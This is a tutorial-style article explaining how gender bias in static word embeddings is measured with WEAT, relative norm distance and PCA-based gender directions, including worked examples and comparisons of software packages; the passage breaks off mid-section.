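# Measuring gender bias in static word embeddings with WEAT, gender directions and RIPA

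## Word vectors and what a gender bias score is meant to measure

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Programs that process language use these vectors as a rough stand-in for meaning, because words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. In a static word embedding, each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in, so "nurse" has the same vector in a hospital report as in a novel.

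Word vectors are learned from large bodies of text, and they pick up gender stereotypes along with meanings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in an embedding trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Researchers have proposed several formulas for turning such patterns into a gender bias score. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares a word's average similarity to a list of male words with its average similarity to a list of female words. Direct bias, proposed by Bolukbasi and colleagues, measures how closely words line up with a single direction running from female to male. The relational inner product association (RIPA) also uses such a direction, but keeps each word's vector at its original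 length. These formulas are equivalent under some conditions, but they can give different answers about which words are biased and which of two embeddings is more biased.

Most language systems now run on contextual models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. Static embeddings are still used where text or computing power is limited, or where a researcher wants a measurement that is easy to inspect. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) list similar uses in *A New Pair of GloVes*. They trained new English vectors on recent text because the popular 2014 set has no entry for "covid". *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?* (2026) argues for using static embeddings for Nahuatl, a Mexican language with little digital text, because they can learn from very small corpora. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*,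 Plisiecki (2026) defends them as measuring instruments for social science and psychology, but concedes that one vector has to average over all of a word's senses. The bias formulas are also used beyond static embeddings. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, describe a software package that applies WEAT to BERT.

### Inner product, length and cosine

All the scores use the inner product of two vectors, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner product of (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, is 12 + 12 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is 5 for both of these vectors. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, so for this pair it is 24/25, or 0.96. It ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction,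 and is 0 for vectors at right angles.

The inner product of two vectors depends on their lengths, but their cosine depends only on the angle between them. For example, doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles its inner product with (4, 3) from 24 to 48 and leaves the cosine at 0.96. Much of the disagreement over scoring rules is about whether length should count. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled every vector to length one before measuring anything, which makes the two quantities equal. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues against the rescaling because length carries information, including some about how frequent a word is.

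### From co-occurrence counts to vectors

Two training methods produced most of the embeddings in the bias literature, and both compute the vectors from counts of which words occur near each other.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from a table of those counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explain the idea with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to turn up near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios were close to one (1.36 and 0.96). So the ratios pick out what separates ice from steam and cancel what the two share. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, and for that reason the method fits vectors whose inner products track log counts:

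w · c + b_w + b_c ≈ log(number of times c occurs near w)

Here w is the vector of a word and c the vector of a neighbouring word. Each word gets two vectors, one for each role. The terms b_w and b_c are one adjustable number per word, which can account for some words being common everywhere. They are called "bias terms", but they have nothing to do with gender. Training minimises the squared error over the nonzero cells of the table, with reduced weight on pairs that occur fewer than 100 times. If "ice" minus "steam" isolates solid from gas, then "he" minus "she" might isolate gender, an assumption that direct bias and RIPA both depend on.

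The other method, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), is part of the word2vec software and never builds the table. The program moves through the text, pairs each word with the words a few positions to either side, and adjusts the vectors so that the inner product of each such pair goes up. For every real pair it also draws k context words at random and pushes their inner products with the word down. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 where these pressures balance. The upward push on a pair grows with the number of times the pair occurs. The downward push grows with k times the number of occurrences that chance alone would produce. Setting the derivative to zero gives

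w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the log of the observed count divided by the count expected by chance.

Suppose a text yields a million word–context pairs, with "nurse" as the word in 1,000 of them and "she" as the context in 10,000. We would expect 10 pairs of "nurse" with "she" by chance. If the text has 40, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39, and with k = 5 the inner product should be near 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22. Suppose "he" is the context in 20,000 pairs and occurs with "nurse" 20 times, as expected by chance. Its PMI with "nurse" is 0, so the inner product should be near −1.61. The two inner products differ by 1.39, the same as the difference in PMI, because the shift by log k cancels.

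Both results are approximations in practice. The equation for SGNS holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair to reach its own best value, and a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce a table with nearly 200,000 rows and columns. On English Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg found that SGNS with 500 dimensions fell short of the best possible value of its training objective by 29.4% at k = 1 and by 6.4% at k = 15. Training also allows larger errors on infrequent pairs, so the vectors of rare words reflect the counts less accurately. The equation describes the product of a word vector and a context vector, but bias scores multiply two word vectors, so applying it to them requires a further assumption about how word and context vectors relate.

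Counting how often a word appears next to gendered words can be a misleading way to measure its gender association. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when they think the reader would not assume it. "Female quarterback" is likewise more frequent than "male quarterback", so a direct count would rate nurses as more male than quarterbacks. A word's vector draws on all the contexts in which the word appears, and in Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

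### The four choices behind a score

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) describe the parts of a bias measurement. The researcher picks target words, whose bias is being measured, such as "poetry" and "drama" for the concept of the arts, and gender words, such as the pair "father" and "mother". A scoring rule computes a number from the vectors of a target word and the gender words. The researcher then combines these numbers into one score for a concept or a whole embedding. Du and colleagues stress that bias is an abstract concept that nobody can observe directly, so each choice can introduce its own error.

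Even the gender words have to be chosen carefully. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" for their early tests because "man" can also mean humankind, or be used as a verb or an exclamation.

The method of combining scores can matter as much as the scoring rule, though it gets less attention. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports cosines between gender words and four occupations in GloVe vectors. Subtracting an occupation's cosine with a female word from its cosine with a male word gives a simple score, positive for male-leaning occupations and negative for female-leaning ones.

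| Target word | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.809 | 0.791 | +0.018 |
| engineer | 0.551 | 0.409 | +0.142 |
| nurse | 0.616 | 0.746 | −0.130 |
| stylist | 0.382 | 0.455 | −0.073 |

The four differences average −0.01, which looks like almost no bias. Averaging their absolute values, as direct bias does, gives 0.09. Subtracting the mean for "nurse" and "stylist" from the mean for "doctor" and "engineer" gives 0.18. WEAT makes this kind of contrast before it rescales the result.

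None of these is a mistake. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) adopts a distinction between skew, where a set of words leans the same way on average, and stereotype, where different groups of words lean in different directions. These four occupations have hardly any skew but a clear stereotype. An average of absolute values cannot distinguish the two patterns.

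### Three claims a score may support

Researchers use bias scores to argue for different conclusions. The most modest is that a word leans male or female in a given embedding. This is a claim about geometry, and it mainly requires a sensible choice of which score counts as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that unequal distances from "nurse" to "woman" and "man" suggest bias. Closeness to "woman" alone proves nothing, since all three words refer to humans and "nurse" is also fairly close to "man".

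A historian or sociologist usually wants to draw conclusions about the text or the people who wrote it. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses WEAT-type scores on historical embeddings to trace, year by year, how strongly words for home, work and politics were associated with words for women or men. For this purpose, the score has to reflect the counts in the text without distortion from the training method. Scores can be checked against a definition from Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which a word is unbiased with respect to a pair such as "male" and "female" if its entries for those two words are equal in the table behind the embedding. In the invented example above, "nurse" is biased by this definition because its PMI is 0 with "he" and 1.39 with "she".

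Under this definition, whether a word is biased can depend on the embedding model, because SGNS is based on a table of PMI values and GloVe on a table of log co-occurrence counts. A word that occurs with "he" and "she" exactly as often as chance predicts has equal PMI with both. But if "he" is the more common pronoun, the word has a higher log count with "he". Taken literally, the definition then makes the word biased in the GloVe table and unbiased in the SGNS table.

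The conclusion that demands the most from a bias score is that one embedding is more biased than another. WEAT and direct bias began as ways to show that bias was present, but Schröder and colleagues observe that later authors widely used them to compare embeddings and to check whether debiasing had worked. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) apply their own bias measure to 2018 Twitter data from 99 countries and 51 US regions, and correlate the results with statistical gender gaps in areas such as education and health. Such comparisons need scores that are on the same scale in every embedding, and two embeddings can rank words similarly without sharing a scale. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations in the Google News embedding and in a GloVe embedding of web text, and the two rankings agreed well (a rank correlation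 of 0.81). Doubling every score in one of the embeddings would double its average bias without changing that correlation.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, object that researchers take a convenient geometric quantity, most often cosine similarity, and rename it as a social concept without enough validation. This habit affects all three conclusions. They cite, among others, the papers that introduced WEAT and direct bias. They worry partly that vectors mix the concept of interest with topic and style. They add that even if the concept were perfectly isolated, nothing would guarantee that cosine, say, is a better measure of it than Euclidean distance. The same problem applies to the choice between scoring rules, which requires evidence from outside the geometry, including evidence on whether the scores predict harm in systems that use the embedding.

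### Words gendered by definition and by stereotype

"Queen" and "nurse" both score as female-leaning, but only the score for "nurse" is a concern. A queen is female by definition, while a nurse can be of any gender, so the association is a stereotype. The scoring rules do not make this distinction, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unbiased word does not either. Researchers have to make it when they choose the target words. Including "businesswoman" in a list of occupations, for example, raises the embedding's average bias even if no stereotype is involved.

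Deciding which words are gendered by definition takes judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with a vocabulary of 26,377 words, picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained words like "female" or "husband", and then removed by hand any that were not clearly gendered, such as "mating". That left 218 words, and they treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. They call the choice subjective and say it should ideally suit the application. Their hard cases include "beard", "rabbi" and "nursing", which is neutral as a profession but female when it means breastfeeding.

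### Two genders only

All three formulas place words on a line between male and female. Other genders have no position on that line, and adding more words to the lists does not easily fix this. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", two pronouns that some non-binary people use. Most of those few were not pronouns, since "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation and "ze" a Polish word. The nearest neighbours of "xe" in their GloVe vectors were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx". "They" is common enough, but much of its use is plural. Dev and colleagues also warn against grouping all non-binary genders into a third category. They consider this counterproductive, and the non-binary people they surveyed perceived it as harmful.

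## WEAT and other scores built on differences of similarity

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science*. They wanted to know whether a program that learns from ordinary text picks up the associations that psychologists find in people, so they modelled WEAT on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

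### The Implicit Association Test

In an IAT, a participant sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flower names and pleasant words might share a key, while insect names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the experimenter swaps the pairing, so flower names share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in reaction time as a sign of how closely people associate the concepts.

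Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. They began with flowers and insects because nearly everyone prefers flowers and nobody considers that preference a social problem. With 32 participants, they reported an effect size of 1.35, calculated as the difference between two mean log reaction times divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

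WEAT uses cosines in place of the IAT's reaction times, so a high cosine between two words corresponds to people pairing two concepts quickly. For flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues obtained an effect size of 1.50. They caution that this is not directly comparable with an IAT effect size, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. The standard deviation in WEAT therefore comes from differences among the words on the lists rather than from people's reaction times.

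### The word score and the test statistic

WEAT needs four lists of words. In a typical gender test, two of them hold target words, such as X = programmer, engineer, scientist and Y = nurse, teacher, librarian. The other two hold gender words, M for male and F for female. Each target word w gets a word score:

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in M) − (mean cosine of w with the words in F)

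If "man" and "woman" are the only gender words, this is the simple difference in the table of four occupations. A positive score again means the word leans male. Longer lists reduce the effect of any one gender word's peculiarities, such as the several meanings of "man".

The test statistic contrasts the two groups of target words:

S = (sum of s over X) − (sum of s over Y)

Caliskan and colleagues require X and Y to be the same size, so dividing S by the number of words in one group gives the difference between the two group means.

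### The effect size

The effect size divides that difference by the standard deviation of all the word scores, with both groups pooled:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose "programmer" and "engineer" have word scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and "teacher" and "nurse" have 0.02 and 0.00. The group means are 0.09 and 0.01, a difference of 0.08. The mean of all four scores is 0.05, so they deviate from it by 0.05, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.05, and the squared deviations add up to 0.0068. Dividing this sum by four, the number of scores, and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of 0.0412 and an effect size of 1.94. Dividing by three instead gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0476 and an effect size of 1.68.

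Dividing every word score by ten doesn't change the WEAT effect size, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. An embedding in which "programmer" scores 0.010 and "nurse" scores 0.000 can therefore have the same effect size as one with associations ten times as strong.

Adding a constant to every score also leaves the effect size unchanged. Subtracting 0.20 from all four turns them into −0.10, −0.12, −0.18 and −0.20. All four words now lean female, but the effect size is still 1.94. A positive effect size therefore means only that the words in X lean more male than the words in Y. GESIS Methods Hub's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial for social scientists, infers from a positive effect size that mathematics words are closer to the male words and arts words closer to the female words. That may be true, but checking it requires the individual word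 scores.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2 when it is computed with the population standard deviation. It reaches these limits only if all the words within each target group have the same score. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is slightly lower and depends on the number of target words. It is 1.73 for four words and 1.94 for sixteen. If all the target words have the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined, even when that score is zero and no word is more similar on average to one attribute set than to the other.

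More variation within the groups lowers the effect size. If the four scores change to 0.14 and 0.04 for one group and 0.03 and −0.01 for the other, the group means stay at 0.09 and 0.01, and both words in the first group still score above both words in the second. But the effect size, computed with the population standard deviation, falls from 1.94 to 1.45.

### How it differs from Cohen's d

GESIS Methods Hub advises reading the WEAT figure like Cohen's d, psychologists' usual effect size for two groups, although the formulas differ. The textbook formula for Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups, while WEAT divides by the spread of all the scores, which includes the gap between the groups. In the example with scores of 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.00, the spread within the groups is 0.0141, so Cohen's d would be 5.7.

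For small effects, the two formulas give similar results. For large effects, the WEAT effect size levels off because widening the gap also increases the denominator. If the gap in the example doubled from 0.08 to 0.16 and the spread within the groups stayed the same, Cohen's d would double, but the WEAT effect size would rise only from 1.94 to 1.98.

PsychWordVec, an R package that Bao (2025) maintains, offers the textbook formula as an option alongside WEAT's own. Its help page, *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, advises against the textbook formula because it may overestimate the effect when the lists are short and their scores vary little. Ethayarajh and colleagues have criticized WEAT's own formula for overestimation too, but on different grounds.

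### The permutation test

A large effect size could arise by chance, especially with short lists. Caliskan and colleagues check for this by pooling the target words, splitting them into two equal groups in every possible way and computing S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original lists. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the aim is to make sure random splits of the same words do not often produce large effects.

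The four words in the example can form six splits, with S equal to 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.16. The real split has S = 0.16, and no other split exceeds it, so the formula gives p = 0. Many statisticians would also count the real split, which gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Four words are too few for a convincing result. With eight words in each group there are 12,870 splits, and the smallest possible p-value under the stricter count is about 0.00008.

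The paper is inconsistent about which words to shuffle. Its prose describes a random permutation of the attribute words, Caliskan and colleagues' term for the lists that the target words are compared with, but its formula reassigns the target words. *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), the manual for another R package, cbn, follows the formula and keeps the attribute words fixed.

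The test is also one-sided, so it counts only splits that go further in the predicted direction. PsychWordVec by default counts large values in either direction, which is more conservative. With groups of equal size, this exactly doubles the p-value, because swapping the two groups in any split gives another split with the sign of S reversed.

A low p-value shows that the two lists differ by more than most random splits of the same words would. It does not measure the size of the difference. Schröder and colleagues point out that a high p-value cannot prove that a stereotype is absent, and critics have shown that hand-picking the gender words can make a result look insignificant.

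### The three gender tests

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on ready-made 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Three of their tests concern gender. Each uses four lists of eight words from earlier IAT studies. A 2016 draft of the paper includes the full lists.

The career and family test compares male first names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill) with female ones (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna). The career words are "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". The family words are "home", "parents", "children", "family", "cousins", "marriage", "wedding" and "relatives".

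The test for mathematics and arts compares the target words "math", "algebra", "geometry", "calculus", "equations", "computation", "numbers" and "addition" with "poetry", "art", "dance", "literature", "novel", "symphony", "drama" and "sculpture". The male words are "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his" and "son", and the female words are their counterparts.

The science and arts test uses "science", "technology", "physics", "chemistry", "Einstein", "NASA", "experiment" and "astronomy" as its science words. Its arts list is the previous one with "Shakespeare" in place of "sculpture". More of the gender words are family terms, with "father", "uncle" and "grandfather" replacing "male", "man" and "boy", while "brother", "son", "he", "his" and "him" stay on the list. Einstein and Shakespeare were both men, so their names may lean male for reasons unrelated to stereotypes about physics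 or literature.

The table below gives the published results for words and for people. The mean differences come from cbn's *Replication*, which reproduces the tests on the same vectors. Caliskan and colleagues round their p-values up.

| Test | Mean difference in cosine | WEAT effect size | WEAT p-value | IAT participants | IAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.158 | 1.81 | 0.001 | 39,000 | 0.72 |
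| Mathematics and arts | 0.025 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 28,000 | 0.82 |
| Science and arts | 0.043 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 91 | 1.47 |

All three results go in the same direction as the human ones. Male names are closer to career words than female names are, relative to family words, and mathematics and science are more strongly associated with male words than the arts are. However, the largest effect in the embedding is for career and family, while the largest in people was for science and arts. That human result comes from a laboratory study, Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald's *Math = Male, Me = Female, Therefore Math ≠ Me*.

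Standardisation also hides how much the mean differences vary between tests. The mean difference for career and family is more than six times that for mathematics and arts, but the effect size is only 1.7 times as large. A mean difference of 0.025 in cosine is small in absolute terms, but it yields a "large" effect because the sixteen word scores in that test are all close together.

The career and family test differs from the other two in another way. Caliskan and colleagues treat the names as the target words, so each name gets a score for leaning towards career or family. The gender words are being scored here, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Swapping the roles would leave the mean difference at 0.158, because it consists of the same four average cosines either way:

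(male, career) − (male, family) − (female, career) + (female, family)

But the standard deviation would then come from the scores of the career and family words, and the permutation test would shuffle those words. Both the effect size and the p-value could change, so 1.81 does not measure quite the same thing as 1.06 and 1.24.

The results do not depend on one set of vectors. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again found large, significant effects. For mathematics and arts, the effect size was 0.97 (p = 0.027).

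### Which standard deviation the software uses

Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula, but their published figures show that they used the sample standard deviation, not the population form. The R package sweater computes the effect size with R's standard function, which uses the sample form, as the code in sweater's *Benchmark* shows. For mathematics and arts it gives 1.055, which matches the published 1.06, while the population form would give 1.09. cbn also obtains 1.055, as well as 1.814 for career and family and 1.237 for science and arts. These two also match the published figures, while the population form would give 1.87 and 1.28. PsychWordVec also uses the sample form by default, which is identical to the original approach according to its help page.

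WEFE, a Python package for measuring bias in embeddings, uses the population form of the standard deviation. Its code keeps NumPy's default, which divides by the number of scores. This makes every effect size 3.3% larger with sixteen target words and about 1% larger with fifty. The *Benchmark* page notes that WEFE's result differs from the published one but doesn't explain why. The choice of standard deviation could by itself cause a mismatch. This choice rarely affects a single study's conclusion, but it can produce a spurious change when someone compares a new figure from one package with an old figure from another.

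Lists of unequal length cause another discrepancy. According to sweater's *Calculation of WEAT effect size*, the package adjusts the variance for the difference in length, but the adjustment does not work well for short lists.

### Scoring one word at a time

The WEAT effect size describes two groups of words, so it cannot rank individual occupations. The plain word score can. Caliskan and colleagues also define a standardised version for a single group of target words, as part of what they call the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT):

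(mean cosine of w with M − mean cosine of w with F) / (standard deviation of w's cosines with all the words in M and F)

They designed it to compare each word's score with a fact about the world, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. The software package PsychWordVec calls it "single-category WEAT", and Chan's *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, the manual for the sweater package, calls it "normalized association score".

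The numerator is the ordinary word score. The denominator, unlike the one in WEAT, measures how much one target word's cosines vary across the gender words. Suppose one word has cosines of 0.30 and 0.26 with two male words and 0.20 and 0.16 with two female words. Another has 0.50 and 0.10 with the male words and 0.40 and 0.00 with the female words. Both have a word score of 0.10. Their standardised scores, using the population standard deviation, are 1.86 and 0.49, because the first word is closer to every male word than to any female word and the second is not. A word that leans weakly but consistently across the gender words can therefore have a higher standardised score than one that leans more strongly but less consistently.

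The score makes sense only with longer word lists, because with one male and one female word the standardisation removes all information about strength. The population standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them, so every word scores either 2 or −2. In Dev and colleagues' vectors, "doctor" and "engineer" would both score 2, although "engineer" leans male about eight times as strongly.

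Caliskan and colleagues also applied it to first names that both men and women have. In cbn's replication, with the signs reversed so that positive means male-leaning, "Kelly" scores −0.99, "Jamie" −0.08 and "Jesse" +0.62.

### Relative norm distance

A related score uses distances instead of cosines. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, wanted to follow stereotypes through the twentieth century with a separate embedding for each decade. They average the vectors of the male words to get one male vector, m, and do the same for the female words to get f. The relative norm distance (RND) of a target word is the difference between its distances to these two points:

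RND(w) = |w − f| − |w − m|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector, so |w − f| is the straight-line distance between w and f. A word closer to the male average gets a positive score. Garg and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their positive scores go to words closer to the female average.

Combining the individual differences gives a score for a whole list of words. This score measures skew, the average lean of the list, which the WEAT effect size cannot detect. GESIS Methods Hub works through an example with 76 occupations in the Google News vectors and twenty gender words on each side. Sweater adds up the scores instead of averaging them, and the total is 6.34 towards male, or about 0.08 per occupation. "Nurse", "midwife" and "housekeeper" are among the occupations that lean female. The total grows with the length of the list, so totals for lists of different lengths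 are not comparable.

Distance and cosine are closely linked. For any two vectors u and v, the squared distance is

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v

If both have length one, the inner product equals the cosine, and this becomes

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit vectors, a higher cosine means a shorter distance. A cosine of 0.96, for example, corresponds to a squared distance of 0.08 and a distance of 0.28. RND and the WEAT word score therefore always have the same sign when they are computed on unit vectors with a single gender pair.

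With longer lists the match is less exact, even if every word vector has length one. The average of several unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than one, and the male and female averages may differ in length. The inner product of w with m is still its mean cosine with the male words, and the same holds for f. Applying the formula for squared distance to both averages and subtracting gives

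|w − f|² − |w − m|² = 2 s(w) + |f|² − |m|²

where s(w) is the WEAT word score. RND is this quantity divided by |w − f| + |w − m|.

The extra term, |f|² − |m|², is the same for every target word and moves the zero point. Suppose m has length 0.8 and f has length 0.7, because the male words on the list are more similar to one another than the female words are. A target word with a mean cosine of 0.2 with both lists has a WEAT word score of zero. Its distance is 1.11 to m and 1.04 to f, so its RND is −0.07, and it counts as female-leaning. If the vectors keep their original lengths, inner products replace the cosines in the formula, and the length of the target word's vector also affects the score.

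In practice, the distance and cosine versions order words in much the same way. Garg and colleagues report a correlation above 0.95 between the two versions of their score. But adding a constant to every score in one version would not change the correlation, so it cannot show whether the two versions agree on which score is neutral. Some of their conclusions depend directly on the neutral point, such as the finding that occupations were on average closer to the male words. They also report that this lean moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the direction of that trend depends little on the neutral point.

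## Direct bias and the gender direction

WEAT compares each target word with two lists of gender words. Direct bias instead measures how closely the target words align with a single vector, the gender direction, regardless of whether they lean male or female. Bolukbasi and colleagues also use this direction to remove gender bias from an embedding.

### One pair or ten

The simplest gender direction comes from a single pair of words. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", then divide by the length of the result:

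g = (he − she) / |he − she|

The inner product of a target word with g is the word's projection on the gender direction. Because Bolukbasi and colleagues use vectors of length one, their projection equals the cosine between the word and g. A positive value means that the word leans male. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their positive scores mean female.)

In the Google News vectors, the occupations at the female end of the gender direction included "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those at the male end included "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain". Ten crowd workers in the United States judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the occupations' projections onto the gender direction was 0.51, so the direction only partly matches the stereotypes people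 recognise.

Any single pair has its own peculiarities. For example, "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" is not. Different pairs also have different associations, and word counts in any finite text are noisy. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combine ten pairs. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They took the 50 most frequent female and the 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind. They then used each pair to guess a word's gender from which member of the pair it was closer to, a test in which random guessing would be right half the time.

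| Gender pair | Correct for words gendered by definition | Correct for stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

All ten pairs do much better than chance, but "female" and "male", the most literal choice, do worst on stereotypes.

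### Principal component analysis

To merge the ten pairs into one direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues use principal component analysis. It looks for the unit vector u that makes the sum of the squared projections of the ten difference vectors as large as possible:

(d₁ · u)² + (d₂ · u)² + … + (d₁₀ · u)²

Here d₁ is the difference between the vectors for the two words in the first pair, and so on. The first principal component is the vector that best fits these differences. The second is the best fit at right angles to the first, and each later one is at right angles to all those before it. In the plot of the results, each difference is scaled to length one so that a pair doesn't dominate just because its two words lie far apart.

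If the ten differences all pointed the same way, the first component would account for all of their variance. In the Google News vectors, it accounts for most of the variance, far more than the first component of ten random vectors would. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports a similar pattern in vectors trained on Wikipedia, with roughly one important gender direction.

Standard software for principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting the average vector. *VERB* (2021), which compares several ways to find a gender direction, notes that pair differences do not need this step. Centring can ruin the result. For example, the male-minus-female differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) both point mainly to the right, and without centring their first component is (1, 0). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component becomes (0, 1), at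 right angles to the direction the two pairs share. The algorithm of Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids this problem by using each word's offset from the midpoint of its pair. The two offsets in each pair are opposites, so their average is already zero.

Papers that cite the measure do not all use the same gender direction. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) points out that the original experiments use only "she" and "he" to identify bias, but all ten word pairs to remove it. The 2020 paper itself uses one pair at a time. A direct bias figure therefore means little unless the writer also states how the gender direction was obtained.

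### From projections to direct bias

For a set of target words that ought to be neutral, direct bias is

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strictly the measure treats small deviations. Suppose four words have cosines of 0.20, −0.10, 0.02 and 0 with the gender direction. With c = 1, direct bias is the average of the absolute values, 0.08. With c = 2, it is 0.013, and nearly all of it comes from the first two words. With c = 0, every nonzero cosine counts as one and a cosine of zero as zero, so the result is 0.75.

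Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest the strictest setting, c = 0, for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. This setting has little practical value as a measurement because hardly any word in a trained embedding has a cosine of exactly zero with the gender direction. Direct bias would therefore be close to 1 for almost any word list in any embedding.

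With c = 1, they report a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, and conclude that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction. The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, because positive and negative values don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged. Word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that a good part of the 0.08 could be noise. The list of extreme occupations and the correlation with crowd ratings are better evidence of stereotypes than the average.

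The absolute value also discards which way each word leans. If a second embedding reversed every stereotype, so that "nurse" leaned male by as much as it had leaned female, and "captain" leaned female, its direct bias would be identical. A researcher needs the signed projections to see which way individual words lean, or whether a whole list leans towards men.

When the gender direction is a principal component, its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to set it before interpreting signed projections. With one word pair, the order of subtraction determines which end is male. Principal component analysis squares every projection, so u and −u fit the data equally well, and reversing the order of a pair changes nothing. The software returns one of the two arbitrarily. The researcher can set the sign by averaging the male-minus-female differences and multiplying the component by −1 if its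 inner product with that average is negative. A wrong sign leaves direct bias unchanged but makes every male-leaning word appear female-leaning, and vice versa. If the gender subspace has two or more dimensions, there is no single sign to set, and Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring a single direction.

### When the principal component misses gender

The first component is the direction along which the pair differences are largest, which need not be the direction they share. Schröder and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. One pair has a female word at (−1, 2) and a male word at (1, −2), and the other has a female word at (−1, −2) and a male word at (1, 2). Both male words are on the right and both female words are on the left, so the horizontal axis separates the genders.

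The male-minus-female differences are (2, −4) and (2, 4). Their squared projections add up to 4 + 4 = 8 along the horizontal axis and 16 + 16 = 32 along the vertical axis. The first principal component is therefore the vertical axis, (0, 1), along which the two differences have opposite signs.

Averaging the two differences gives a different direction. The vertical parts cancel, which leaves (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length one. The table compares the two directions for a target word on each axis.

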